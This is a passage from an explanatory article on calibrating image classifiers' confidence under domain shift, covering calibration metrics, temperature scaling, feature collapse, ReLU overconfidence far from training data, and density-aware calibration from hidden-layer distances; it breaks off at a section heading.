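# Using hidden layers to calibrate a neural network's confidence under domain shift

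## Confidence, calibration and the layers of a network

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one of a fixed set of classes. It also outputs its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples of why this matters. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network has low confidence.

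Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers usually correct this after training by using labelled examples to adjust the network's final outputs. This method, called post-hoc calibration, works well when new inputs resemble the training data, but much less well when the inputs change, for instance after a hospital replaces its scanner. Some researchers therefore also use the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, to judge how far to trust a prediction.

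### From a photograph to a confidence

A ResNet-18, a small image classifier in the ResNet family, might be trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and then given a photograph of a cat. It receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. The first layers shrink the grid to 56 by 56 positions, with 64 numbers, called activations, at each. Four groups of blocks follow. Each group after the first halves the grid's width and height and doubles the number of activations per position, so the last group outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 512 activations at each position. Early activations tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones to larger, more specific patterns.

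The blocks in this network are residual blocks. Each passes its input through two or three convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the grid, and then adds the original input to the result. If the layers compute F(x) from the input x, the block outputs x + F(x), so F(x) is a correction to the input. Adding the input in this way makes it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers.

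Transformers use a different block. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A language model likewise turns each word or piece of a word into a token. A transformer block then processes the tokens in two steps. The first step, attention, gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. In the second step, a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the vectors they started from, as a residual block does.

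Papers use the word "block" loosely. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) treats each of the four groups in a ResNet-18 as one block, though each group holds two residual blocks. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues, 2022) likewise splits a network into a sequence of blocks chosen from what the architecture offers. VGG, an older type of image network, has no residual blocks, so *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* uses the five points where the grid shrinks.

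A grid of activations is awkward to compare between images, so researchers usually average it over all positions, or over all tokens in a transformer. This average is the input's feature vector at that layer. After the last group of the ResNet-18, the feature vector contains 512 numbers and is also the network's penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output.

From them the final layer computes one raw score per class, 1,000 in all. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

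$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

If a network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and their logits are 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.844.

### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration would mean that, for every value p, predictions with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. No finite test set can confirm this exactly, because hardly any two predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual way round the problem is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) does this with M bins of equal width:

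$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| the number that fall into bin m, acc(B_m) the share of those that are correct, and conf(B_m) their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and we sort them into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above 0.5.

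| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.34 (wrong), 0.38, 0.42 (wrong), 0.46 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.84, 0.86 (wrong), 0.88, 0.92, 0.94 (wrong), 0.96 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The first bin holds 40% of the predictions and the second holds 60%, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.18. Many papers report ECE multiplied by 100, and most of the relevant studies use 15 bins.

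The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all ten predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.70, the accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is only 0.10, because the underconfidence in the lower half cancels part of the overconfidence in the upper half. Using more bins can reduce this cancellation, but it leaves fewer predictions in each bin for estimating accuracy. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) spreads nine predictions over ten bins. Half the bins are empty, and some of the others hold a single prediction, so their accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

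Even when ECE is computed without bins, a small change in the predictions can make it jump. In one example, two inputs are equally common, and the first always belongs to a class while the second never does. A predictor that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of exactly zero, since half of the inputs do belong to the class. If the first probability rises to 0.501 and the second falls to 0.499, both predictions become more accurate, but ECE rises to 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), which gives a version of this example, calls ECE "highly discontinuous" for this reason.

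A predictor can also score well without distinguishing between inputs, which is a worse weakness for anyone comparing methods. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat, 0.7" every time has an ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms. An honest forecaster can even score worse than an uninformative one. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets an ECE of at least one third, while one who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows.

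Two other scores close this loophole. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, averaged over N inputs:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the inputs, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Lower values are better for both the NLL and the Brier score. In the three-class example, if the picture shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.04 and the NLL is 0.17. If it shows a dog, the scores are 1.50 and 2.17. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but the NLL grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Khalifa and colleagues omit a constant term from the Brier score, which makes their values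 lower by 1 and often negative.

Both are proper scores, which means a predictor gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. They need no bins, and they use the probabilities of all the classes, while ECE uses only the top one. However, they measure calibration and accuracy together, so a lower Brier score may come from better-calibrated confidence or from more correct answers.

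Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested how much the choice of score matters. They fitted corrections to a widely used vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images and evaluated them on 40,000 others. One correction was temperature scaling, the standard method, which divides all logits by a single number. Another, a deliberate trick, replaced the confidence of every prediction with the network's average accuracy on the 10,000 fitting images and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

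| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| One constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

All figures are multiplied by 100. Judged by ECE and accuracy, the trick is well ahead, even though it discards all the network's information about which predictions to doubt. NLL and the Brier score both reveal this loss. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the method also does well on one of these proper scores.

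### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence may come from training. Networks usually learn by lowering the NLL on their training data. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

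Temperature scaling corrects this with one number, the temperature T, which is always positive:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/K. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples that the network did not train on.

Suppose, artificially, that there are ten such examples and the network outputs the logits 3, 1 and 0 for all of them, but only seven show cats, while two show dogs and one a frog. The confidence is 0.844 and the accuracy 0.70. At T = 1 the average NLL is 0.87. At T = 2 the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the confidence falls to 0.63 and the NLL to 0.81. The NLL is lowest at about T = 1.57, where it is 0.80 and the confidence is 0.70. With real data the logits differ from one image to the next, but the same temperature has to be used for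 all of them.

Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order, and the exponential function preserves that order too, so the highest logit still yields the highest probability. Linear corrections multiply the logits by a matrix and may add a constant to each. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class.

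More flexible linear corrections also need more data. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% before correction, 1.26% after temperature scaling and 25.49% after a full matrix correction. With 100 classes, the matrix correction has 10,100 adjustable numbers, and they had 5,000 images to fit them on. A single temperature is hard to overfit, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the fitting data, the NLL is lowest at a temperature of zero, which means total certainty. With a small sample this can happen by luck, and the correction then makes overconfidence worse.

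All of this depends on keeping three sets of data apart. The network learns from the training set. Engineers fit the temperature, or any other post-hoc correction, on the validation set, then measure the result on the test set, which neither step has used. If they fitted the temperature on the training set, where the network is nearly always right, they would conclude that its high confidence was justified. For each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Tomani and colleagues use 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. For ImageNet, they use about 1.28 million, 12,500 and 37,500.

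Methods that use hidden layers may use the training set a second time. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, train small classifiers on the features of intermediate blocks with the original training data, and use the validation data only to decide how much weight each classifier gets. The validation set can therefore be as small as for temperature scaling.

### Domain shift and new classes

In the standard procedure, all three sets come from the same distribution, and inputs from that distribution are called in-domain. After deployment, inputs may differ from it in one of two ways, which require different treatment.

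Under domain shift the inputs change but the classes stay the same. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The network can still be right, but its accuracy usually falls, and a well-calibrated confidence should fall by the same amount. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises their results: accuracy and calibration both deteriorate with the shift. A temperature fitted on in-domain data often leaves confidence too high.

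A new-class input, such as an X-ray shown to an animal classifier, belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Every possible answer is wrong, so there is no accuracy for the confidence to match, and it is more useful to test whether confidence is lower on such inputs than on ordinary ones. Tomani and colleagues do this with ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in 313 classes, 200 of which are not among their ImageNet classes. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" both for new-class inputs and for shifted inputs from familiar classes. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, apply it to corrupted images of familiar classes. Readers therefore have to check which kind of test a reported gain comes from.

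Most experiments on domain shift use artificially damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, and called the result ImageNet-C. They made a CIFAR-10 version in the same way, and versions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together go by the name CIFAR-C. They also supplied four extra types, so that researchers could tune their methods without touching the main fifteen. Tomani and colleagues test on 18 of these 19 types, leaving out frosted-glass blur:

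- noise: Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, Gaussian, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness and spatter
- digital: elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression, contrast and saturation

Applying 18 types of damage at five severities gives 90 damaged versions of each test set. Severity 0 stands for the clean images, and a typical main result is the ECE averaged over all types and severities. These sets are useful because the correct labels are known and the shift grows in controlled steps, so one can measure how the gap between confidence and accuracy grows. But the damage is synthetic, and some of it is far heavier than a working camera would produce.

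In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts. They assembled eight tasks in which the shift comes from how the images were produced.

| Data | Task | What changes between training and use |
|---|---|---|
| CXR | Finding or no finding on a chest X-ray | Scanner, patients, share of diseased cases |
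| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | Equipment, country, share of each grade |
| EMBED | Breast density on mammograms | Scanner model |
| CameLyon | Two classes of tissue image | Hospital and staining of the samples |
| iCam | 182 classes in wildlife-camera pictures | Location, share of each class |
| Living17, Entity30 | 17 and 30 broad categories | Subtypes within each category |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | Photographs give way to sketches, paintings and clip art |

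Several of these shifts change the class proportions as well as the look of the images, which no corruption benchmark does. Researchers also can't adjust their severity. In RETINA, for instance, models are trained on one collection of eye photographs and tested on two others, with 1,744 and 3,662 images, so the size of the shift depends on how those existing collections differ.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

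Calibration concerns the value of the confidence, but for some purposes only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters. A clinic that can have a specialist review only one scan in ten needs the network's mistakes to rank lowest in confidence, whether their values are 0.3 or 0.6.

The usual measure of order is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. The ten predictions in the ECE example include six correct and four incorrect, which makes 24 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

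Halving all ten confidences preserves their order and therefore the AUROC, but the average confidence drops to 0.35 against an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE with the same two bins rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The constant-confidence trick has an ECE close to zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Good ranking and good calibration therefore don't guarantee each other, and several studies of hidden layers, especially those on language models, measure only ranking. Their results show that the hidden layers carry information about correctness, but not whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

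Temperature scaling does little to improve the ranking of inputs by confidence. With two classes, a single temperature cannot change the order, but with more classes it can swap some inputs, because logits below the top two also affect the confidence. A method that gives each input its own temperature can reorder inputs much more freely, so it can improve or worsen the AUROC without changing any predicted class.

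AUROC can be misleadingly high when one group is much smaller than the other, so many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR, also AUPR). If we accept only predictions above a confidence threshold, precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct predictions that are accepted. In the running example, three predictions are above a threshold of 0.9 and two of them are correct, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.33. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold is lowered gives the curve. The area under it, computed as the average of the precision at each correct prediction, is about 0.74.

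The same definitions work for new-class inputs, with in-domain inputs replacing correct predictions and new-class inputs replacing incorrect ones. An AUCPR needs more careful reading than an AUROC because its chance level is the share of positive cases. That share is 0.6 in the example and would be 0.4 if incorrect predictions counted as the positives. The same AUCPR of 0.74 would be no better than chance for a classifier that is right 74% of the time.

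## Why logits alone can miss a shift

Temperature scaling and most other post-hoc corrections use only the logits. Under domain shift, this can leave confidence too high for four reasons. First, a temperature fitted in advance is the same for every input. Second, the last layer drops part of the feature vector when it computes the logits. Third, earlier layers may already have dropped some of the differences between inputs. Fourth, in many networks confidence rises towards 1 as an input moves far from the training data. Logits still hold some information about a shift.

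### One temperature for every input

In the earlier example, pictures with the logits 3, 1 and 0 showed a cat 70% of the time, and a temperature of 1.57 brought the confidence down to 0.70. Suppose the camera lens then gets dirty, and pictures with these logits show a cat only half the time. A temperature of about 3.6 would now give the right confidence, but the correction still divides by 1.57 and outputs 0.70. In practice, a dirty lens also changes the logits, usually moving them closer together. This lowers confidence at any temperature, but often by too little.

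Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on 80 damaged versions of each image set. Temperature scaling lowered the median ECE of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049, and that of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 0.102 to 0.072. However, the ECE was still 0.18 or higher on a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 sets. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online adverts, and simulated a shift by replacing some categories in the data with random ones. In this test, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

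One remedy is to fit the temperature on shifted data. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to chance. They then tested these temperatures on images damaged in other ways. The table gives the mean ECE for five of their eleven networks.

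| Network | No correction | Temperature from clean images | Temperature from noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 |

The temperature fitted on clean images beat no correction for nine of the eleven networks, and the one fitted on noisy images beat the clean-image temperature for nine of the eleven. But on clean or lightly damaged ImageNet pictures, the noisy-image temperature left the ECE about as high as with no correction. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature may not be flexible enough to suit every level of shift.

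Some newer networks start out underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt-B, BEiT-B/16 and EVA-S/14) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-S3-B). They fitted each correction on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest, on ImageNet-C, and on two sets of undamaged photographs. ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000 new pictures collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A holds 7,500 pictures selected because they mislead a ResNet-50.

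Temperature scaling worked very well in-domain, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under heavy corruption, it could make calibration worse. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, even though that shift is fairly mild. ConvNeXt's calibration improved on ImageNet-V2 but worsened on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-50 and the ViT improved on both.

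Made-up numbers can illustrate the cause. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86 on clean images, and 0.60 for both on damaged ones. The fitted temperature is below 1 and raises the clean confidence to 0.86. It also raises confidence on the damaged images, perhaps to 0.72, which creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. Hekler and colleagues tried three more flexible corrections that also use only the network's outputs, and all three made EVA worse at severities 4 and 5.

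The newer networks are still a reasonable choice, because their ECE was lower than that of the older ones even after a harmful correction. Their unusual behaviour seems to depend on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, ECE under corruption rose with the error rate in all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result when it tested large pretrained networks on satellite images with increasing cloud cover. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling barely changed one network's ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. By severity 4 it was raising ECE, yet it still lowered NLL at severity 5, so whether it helps at high severity depends on the metric.

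These results are evidence against a fixed temperature fitted on clean data, but not against logits in general. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that, for classifiers built on large pretrained networks, two corrections that don't use hidden layers still improved calibration under shift. These were energy-based scaling, which sets a temperature for each input from its logits, and temperature scaling fitted with extra images from new classes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a way to set a temperature for a whole test set without labels, by choosing the one that brings a large pretrained network's predictions closest to those of a second network on the new data.

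Other methods adjust the confidence for each input using information from outside the logits. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration Under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the logits by a ratio that compares how common the input is in the training domain and in the new one. A ratio of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2, and lowers the confidence for logits of 3, 1 and 0 from 0.84 to 0.63. The method needs unlabelled data from the new domain and a second network that learns during training to tell the domains apart. Density-aware calibration (DAC), which Tomani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, needs neither because it sets each input's temperature from distances in the hidden layers.

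### Directions that the last layer discards

Any correction that uses only logits, however flexible, gives the same confidence to two inputs with identical logits. Such inputs can still differ in the penultimate layer. Suppose this layer has three features, and the first two are the logits of two classes. An in-domain picture has the feature vector (3, 1, 0), and a picture from a new camera has (3, 1, 5). Both have logits 3 and 1, so softmax gives both a confidence of 0.88.

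A method that compares feature vectors can separate these two vectors. Such methods often scale each vector to unit length first, which gives roughly (0.95, 0.32, 0) and (0.51, 0.17, 0.85). The distance between these points is about 0.965, compared with 1.41 for two unit vectors at right angles.

In a real network, a discarded direction usually combines several features. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of all features plus a constant, so it discards any direction in which the features can change without changing any logit. With N features and K classes, it discards at least N − K independent directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a version with ten classes discards at least 502.

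With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same ResNet-18 has more logits than features. Its last layer need not discard any direction, so one can normally reconstruct the feature vector exactly from the logits. A ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, still discards at least 1,048 directions. Whether the logits lose information therefore depends on the network and the number of classes. When they lose none, a method that uses all the logits has access to everything in the penultimate layer, although the confidence itself is still a single number.

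*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the discarded directions help detect inputs from new classes. The experiment used BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet, and measured the angle between each feature vector and the part of feature space that affects the logits. In the three-feature example, this angle is 0° for the first picture and 58° for the second. The angle alone separated ImageNet pictures from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 95.50%, better than the scores computed from logits or probabilities.

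That is strong evidence for texture pictures, but it concerns ranking and new classes, not calibration on familiar ones. A change in a discarded direction may also be harmless. If the third feature in the example measures the colour of the background, the network may be just as accurate when the feature is 5 as when it is 0, in which case lowering its confidence would make calibration worse. The algebra proves only that a change can leave the logits the same, and experiments are needed to find out whether such a change comes with more mistakes.

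### Differences that earlier layers have already lost

The penultimate layer can also miss a shift, because earlier layers may have mapped unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They attribute it to the training objective, which rewards separating the classes but not preserving any other information about the input.

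In one example, each input has two numbers, both usually between about −3 and 3. The class depends only on the sign of the first number, apart from a few randomly flipped labels. The best classifier ignores the second number, so a network may learn features that leave it out. The input (1, 1000) lies far outside the training data, but its features may be the same as those of (1, 0), in which case no distance computed from them can distinguish the two inputs.

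Whether a method should flag this input depends on what the numbers represent. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that a value of 1000 is worth noticing if the numbers are medical measurements, but the network is right to ignore the second number if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data alone is not enough to determine which case applies.

Collapse is a reason to look at layers before the penultimate one. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so two inputs with identical activations at one layer have identical activations at every later layer. A later layer therefore cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one. This holds for complete activations but not for averaged feature vectors. Two pictures made of the same patches in a different order can have nearly the same average at an early layer and clearly different averages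 at a later one, because later activations depend on how the patches fit together.

Information can also be present but hard to use. The pixels determine whether a picture shows a cat, but no simple weighted sum of them gives the answer, and two photographs of the same cat may differ more in pixel values than photographs of a cat and a dog. Later layers rearrange the information so that a linear classifier or a distance measure can identify the class. Choosing a layer therefore means balancing how much information the network has kept against how easy that information is to use.

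Some researchers try to prevent collapse during training. They require the distance between two feature vectors, h(x) and h(x′), to stay within fixed multiples of the distance d between the inputs:

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,x'),\qquad 0<L_1<L_2$$

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same features, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing too much when the pixels change in meaningless ways. The upper limit alone is not enough because a network that maps all inputs to one point satisfies it.

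Residual blocks make the lower limit easier to meet. A residual block outputs x + F(x). If F changes by at most half the distance between two inputs, the block's outputs differ by at least half that distance. Ordinary training does not restrict F in this way. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared the two-sided limit with training the network to also reconstruct its input from the features. The two-sided limit reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, but reconstruction did not prevent it.

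Both remedies change how the network is trained, so they cannot help someone who has to correct an existing one. For post-hoc methods, collapse is a reason to look beyond the logits, but it may also affect any hidden layer to some degree. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) cites it to explain why distances and densities in feature space can fail.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input to such a network eventually drives its confidence to 1.

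1. For a given input, some ReLUs output zero and the rest pass their activation on. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are only finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Each region has flat sides and is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

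2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there.

3. In this last region, the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where the vector v_k and the number a_k are fixed. If no two classes have the same vector, then for almost every x one class has the largest product v_k · x. As α grows, its lead over every other class grows in proportion.

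4. The confidence depends only on these leads:

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\left[\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x\,+\,a_k-a_l\right]}}$$

As all the leads grow without limit, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the larger logit exceeds the other by 0.1α. The confidence is 0.52 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 50. A temperature of 2 halves the difference between the logits, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 100 instead, but it still approaches 1 as α grows, as it does with any fixed temperature.

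The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ordinary pooling, but not transformers, because attention is not linear within regions. "Almost every" excludes only directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires that no two classes share a vector, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak for a normally trained network.

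A more serious limit is that pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a photograph up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much scaling it takes to reach 99.9% confidence, multiplying 10,000 images of random noise by growing factors. In a second test they moved the scaled images back into the range of valid pixel values. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

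| Training data | Median scaling factor for 99.9% confidence | Share of valid images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

It is easy to produce meaningless but valid images that a network classifies with extreme confidence. But these images are deliberately constructed, so we can learn little from them about fog, blur or a new scanner.

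Hidden layers do not automatically solve the problem either. By the same argument about regions, the activations at each hidden layer also become linear in α along this line. The distance from an input's raw feature vector to the training features therefore normally grows without limit, which would reveal that the input is far from the training data. But if a method first scales feature vectors to unit length, it compares only their directions. The input's direction converges as α grows, so the distance approaches a fixed value, which may be large or small.

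### Shift information in the logits

Logits change under most shifts. When Tomani and colleagues sheared CIFAR-10 pictures by increasing angles, the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) rose for every correction they tested. ECE rose as well, because the predictions became less certain but not by enough to match the loss of accuracy.

Confidence also distinguishes many inputs from new classes from familiar ones. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose confidence averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on images of house numbers. An average of 0.80 is far too high for images that belong to none of the classes, but confidence still separated the two sets much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.85.

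The logits contain information that the confidence leaves out. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the pairs (3, 1) and (10, 8) both give a confidence of 0.88. The energy score measures their overall size instead:

$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

The score is 3.13 for the first pair and 10.13 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to have larger logits, so a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. The ReLU theorem shows where this can fail. As an input moves far from the training data, the leading logit often grows, and the score grows with it.

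The outputs of several networks are more informative still. When Ovadia and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, the median ECE on corrupted ImageNet images was 0.032, less than half of the 0.072 with temperature scaling. This method doesn't use hidden layers, but training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation.

Scores based only on features also have weaknesses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they did worse on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, than on textures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such scores ignoring which class an input resembles, which matters when the differences between classes are subtle. Their own score, ViM, therefore combines features with logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it as the distance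 of a feature vector from the main directions of the training features, multiplied by a constant, minus the energy score. Over four sets of images from new classes, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.91% with BiT, against 86.62% for the best of the other methods.

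## Setting the temperature from distances at several layers

ViM combines features and logits into a non-probabilistic score for detecting new classes. Density-aware calibration (DAC) uses both to correct the network's confidence. It divides each input's logits by a temperature that rises as the input's features get further from those of the training examples. Tomani and colleagues assume that a network is less reliable on inputs with few training examples near them in feature space. DAC leaves the network unchanged and needs only the training set and a labelled in-domain validation set, not examples of the shift.

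### The algorithm

To prepare DAC, engineers choose some of the network's layers, usually the last layer of each block, and run training examples through the network. At each chosen layer they compute each example's feature vector, scale it to length 1 and store it. DAC then processes each new input x in five steps:

1. At each chosen layer l, it computes the input's feature vector and scales it to length 1 in the same way.
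2. It measures the straight-line distance from this vector to every stored vector at that layer.
3. It sorts these distances and keeps the k-th smallest, the neighbour distance s_l.
4. It multiplies each layer's neighbour distance by a weight w_l, adds up the results, and adds a constant w_0. The total is the input's temperature, S(x).
5. It divides all the logits z by S(x).

With L chosen layers, this gives

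$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,s_l,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{S(x)}\right)$$

If every layer weight is zero, S(x) equals w_0 for all inputs, and DAC becomes ordinary temperature scaling.

Suppose a network outputs the logits 4, 2 and 0, and DAC uses two layers with w_0 = 0.5, w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 1. For an ordinary picture with neighbour distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the temperature is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.5. A blurred picture with the same logits might have distances of 0.7 and 0.9, which give a temperature of 2.8.

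| Picture | Distances | S(x) | Logits after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, before correction | – | – | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 0.75 |
| Blurred | 0.7 and 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.43, 0.71, 0 | 0.58 |

DAC can also change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. A third picture, with logits 3, 1.5 and 0, has a confidence of 0.79 before correction, below the blurred picture's 0.87. If its distances are also 0.3 and 0.4, DAC lowers its confidence to 0.67, which is above the blurred picture's corrected confidence of 0.58.

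### Measuring the distance

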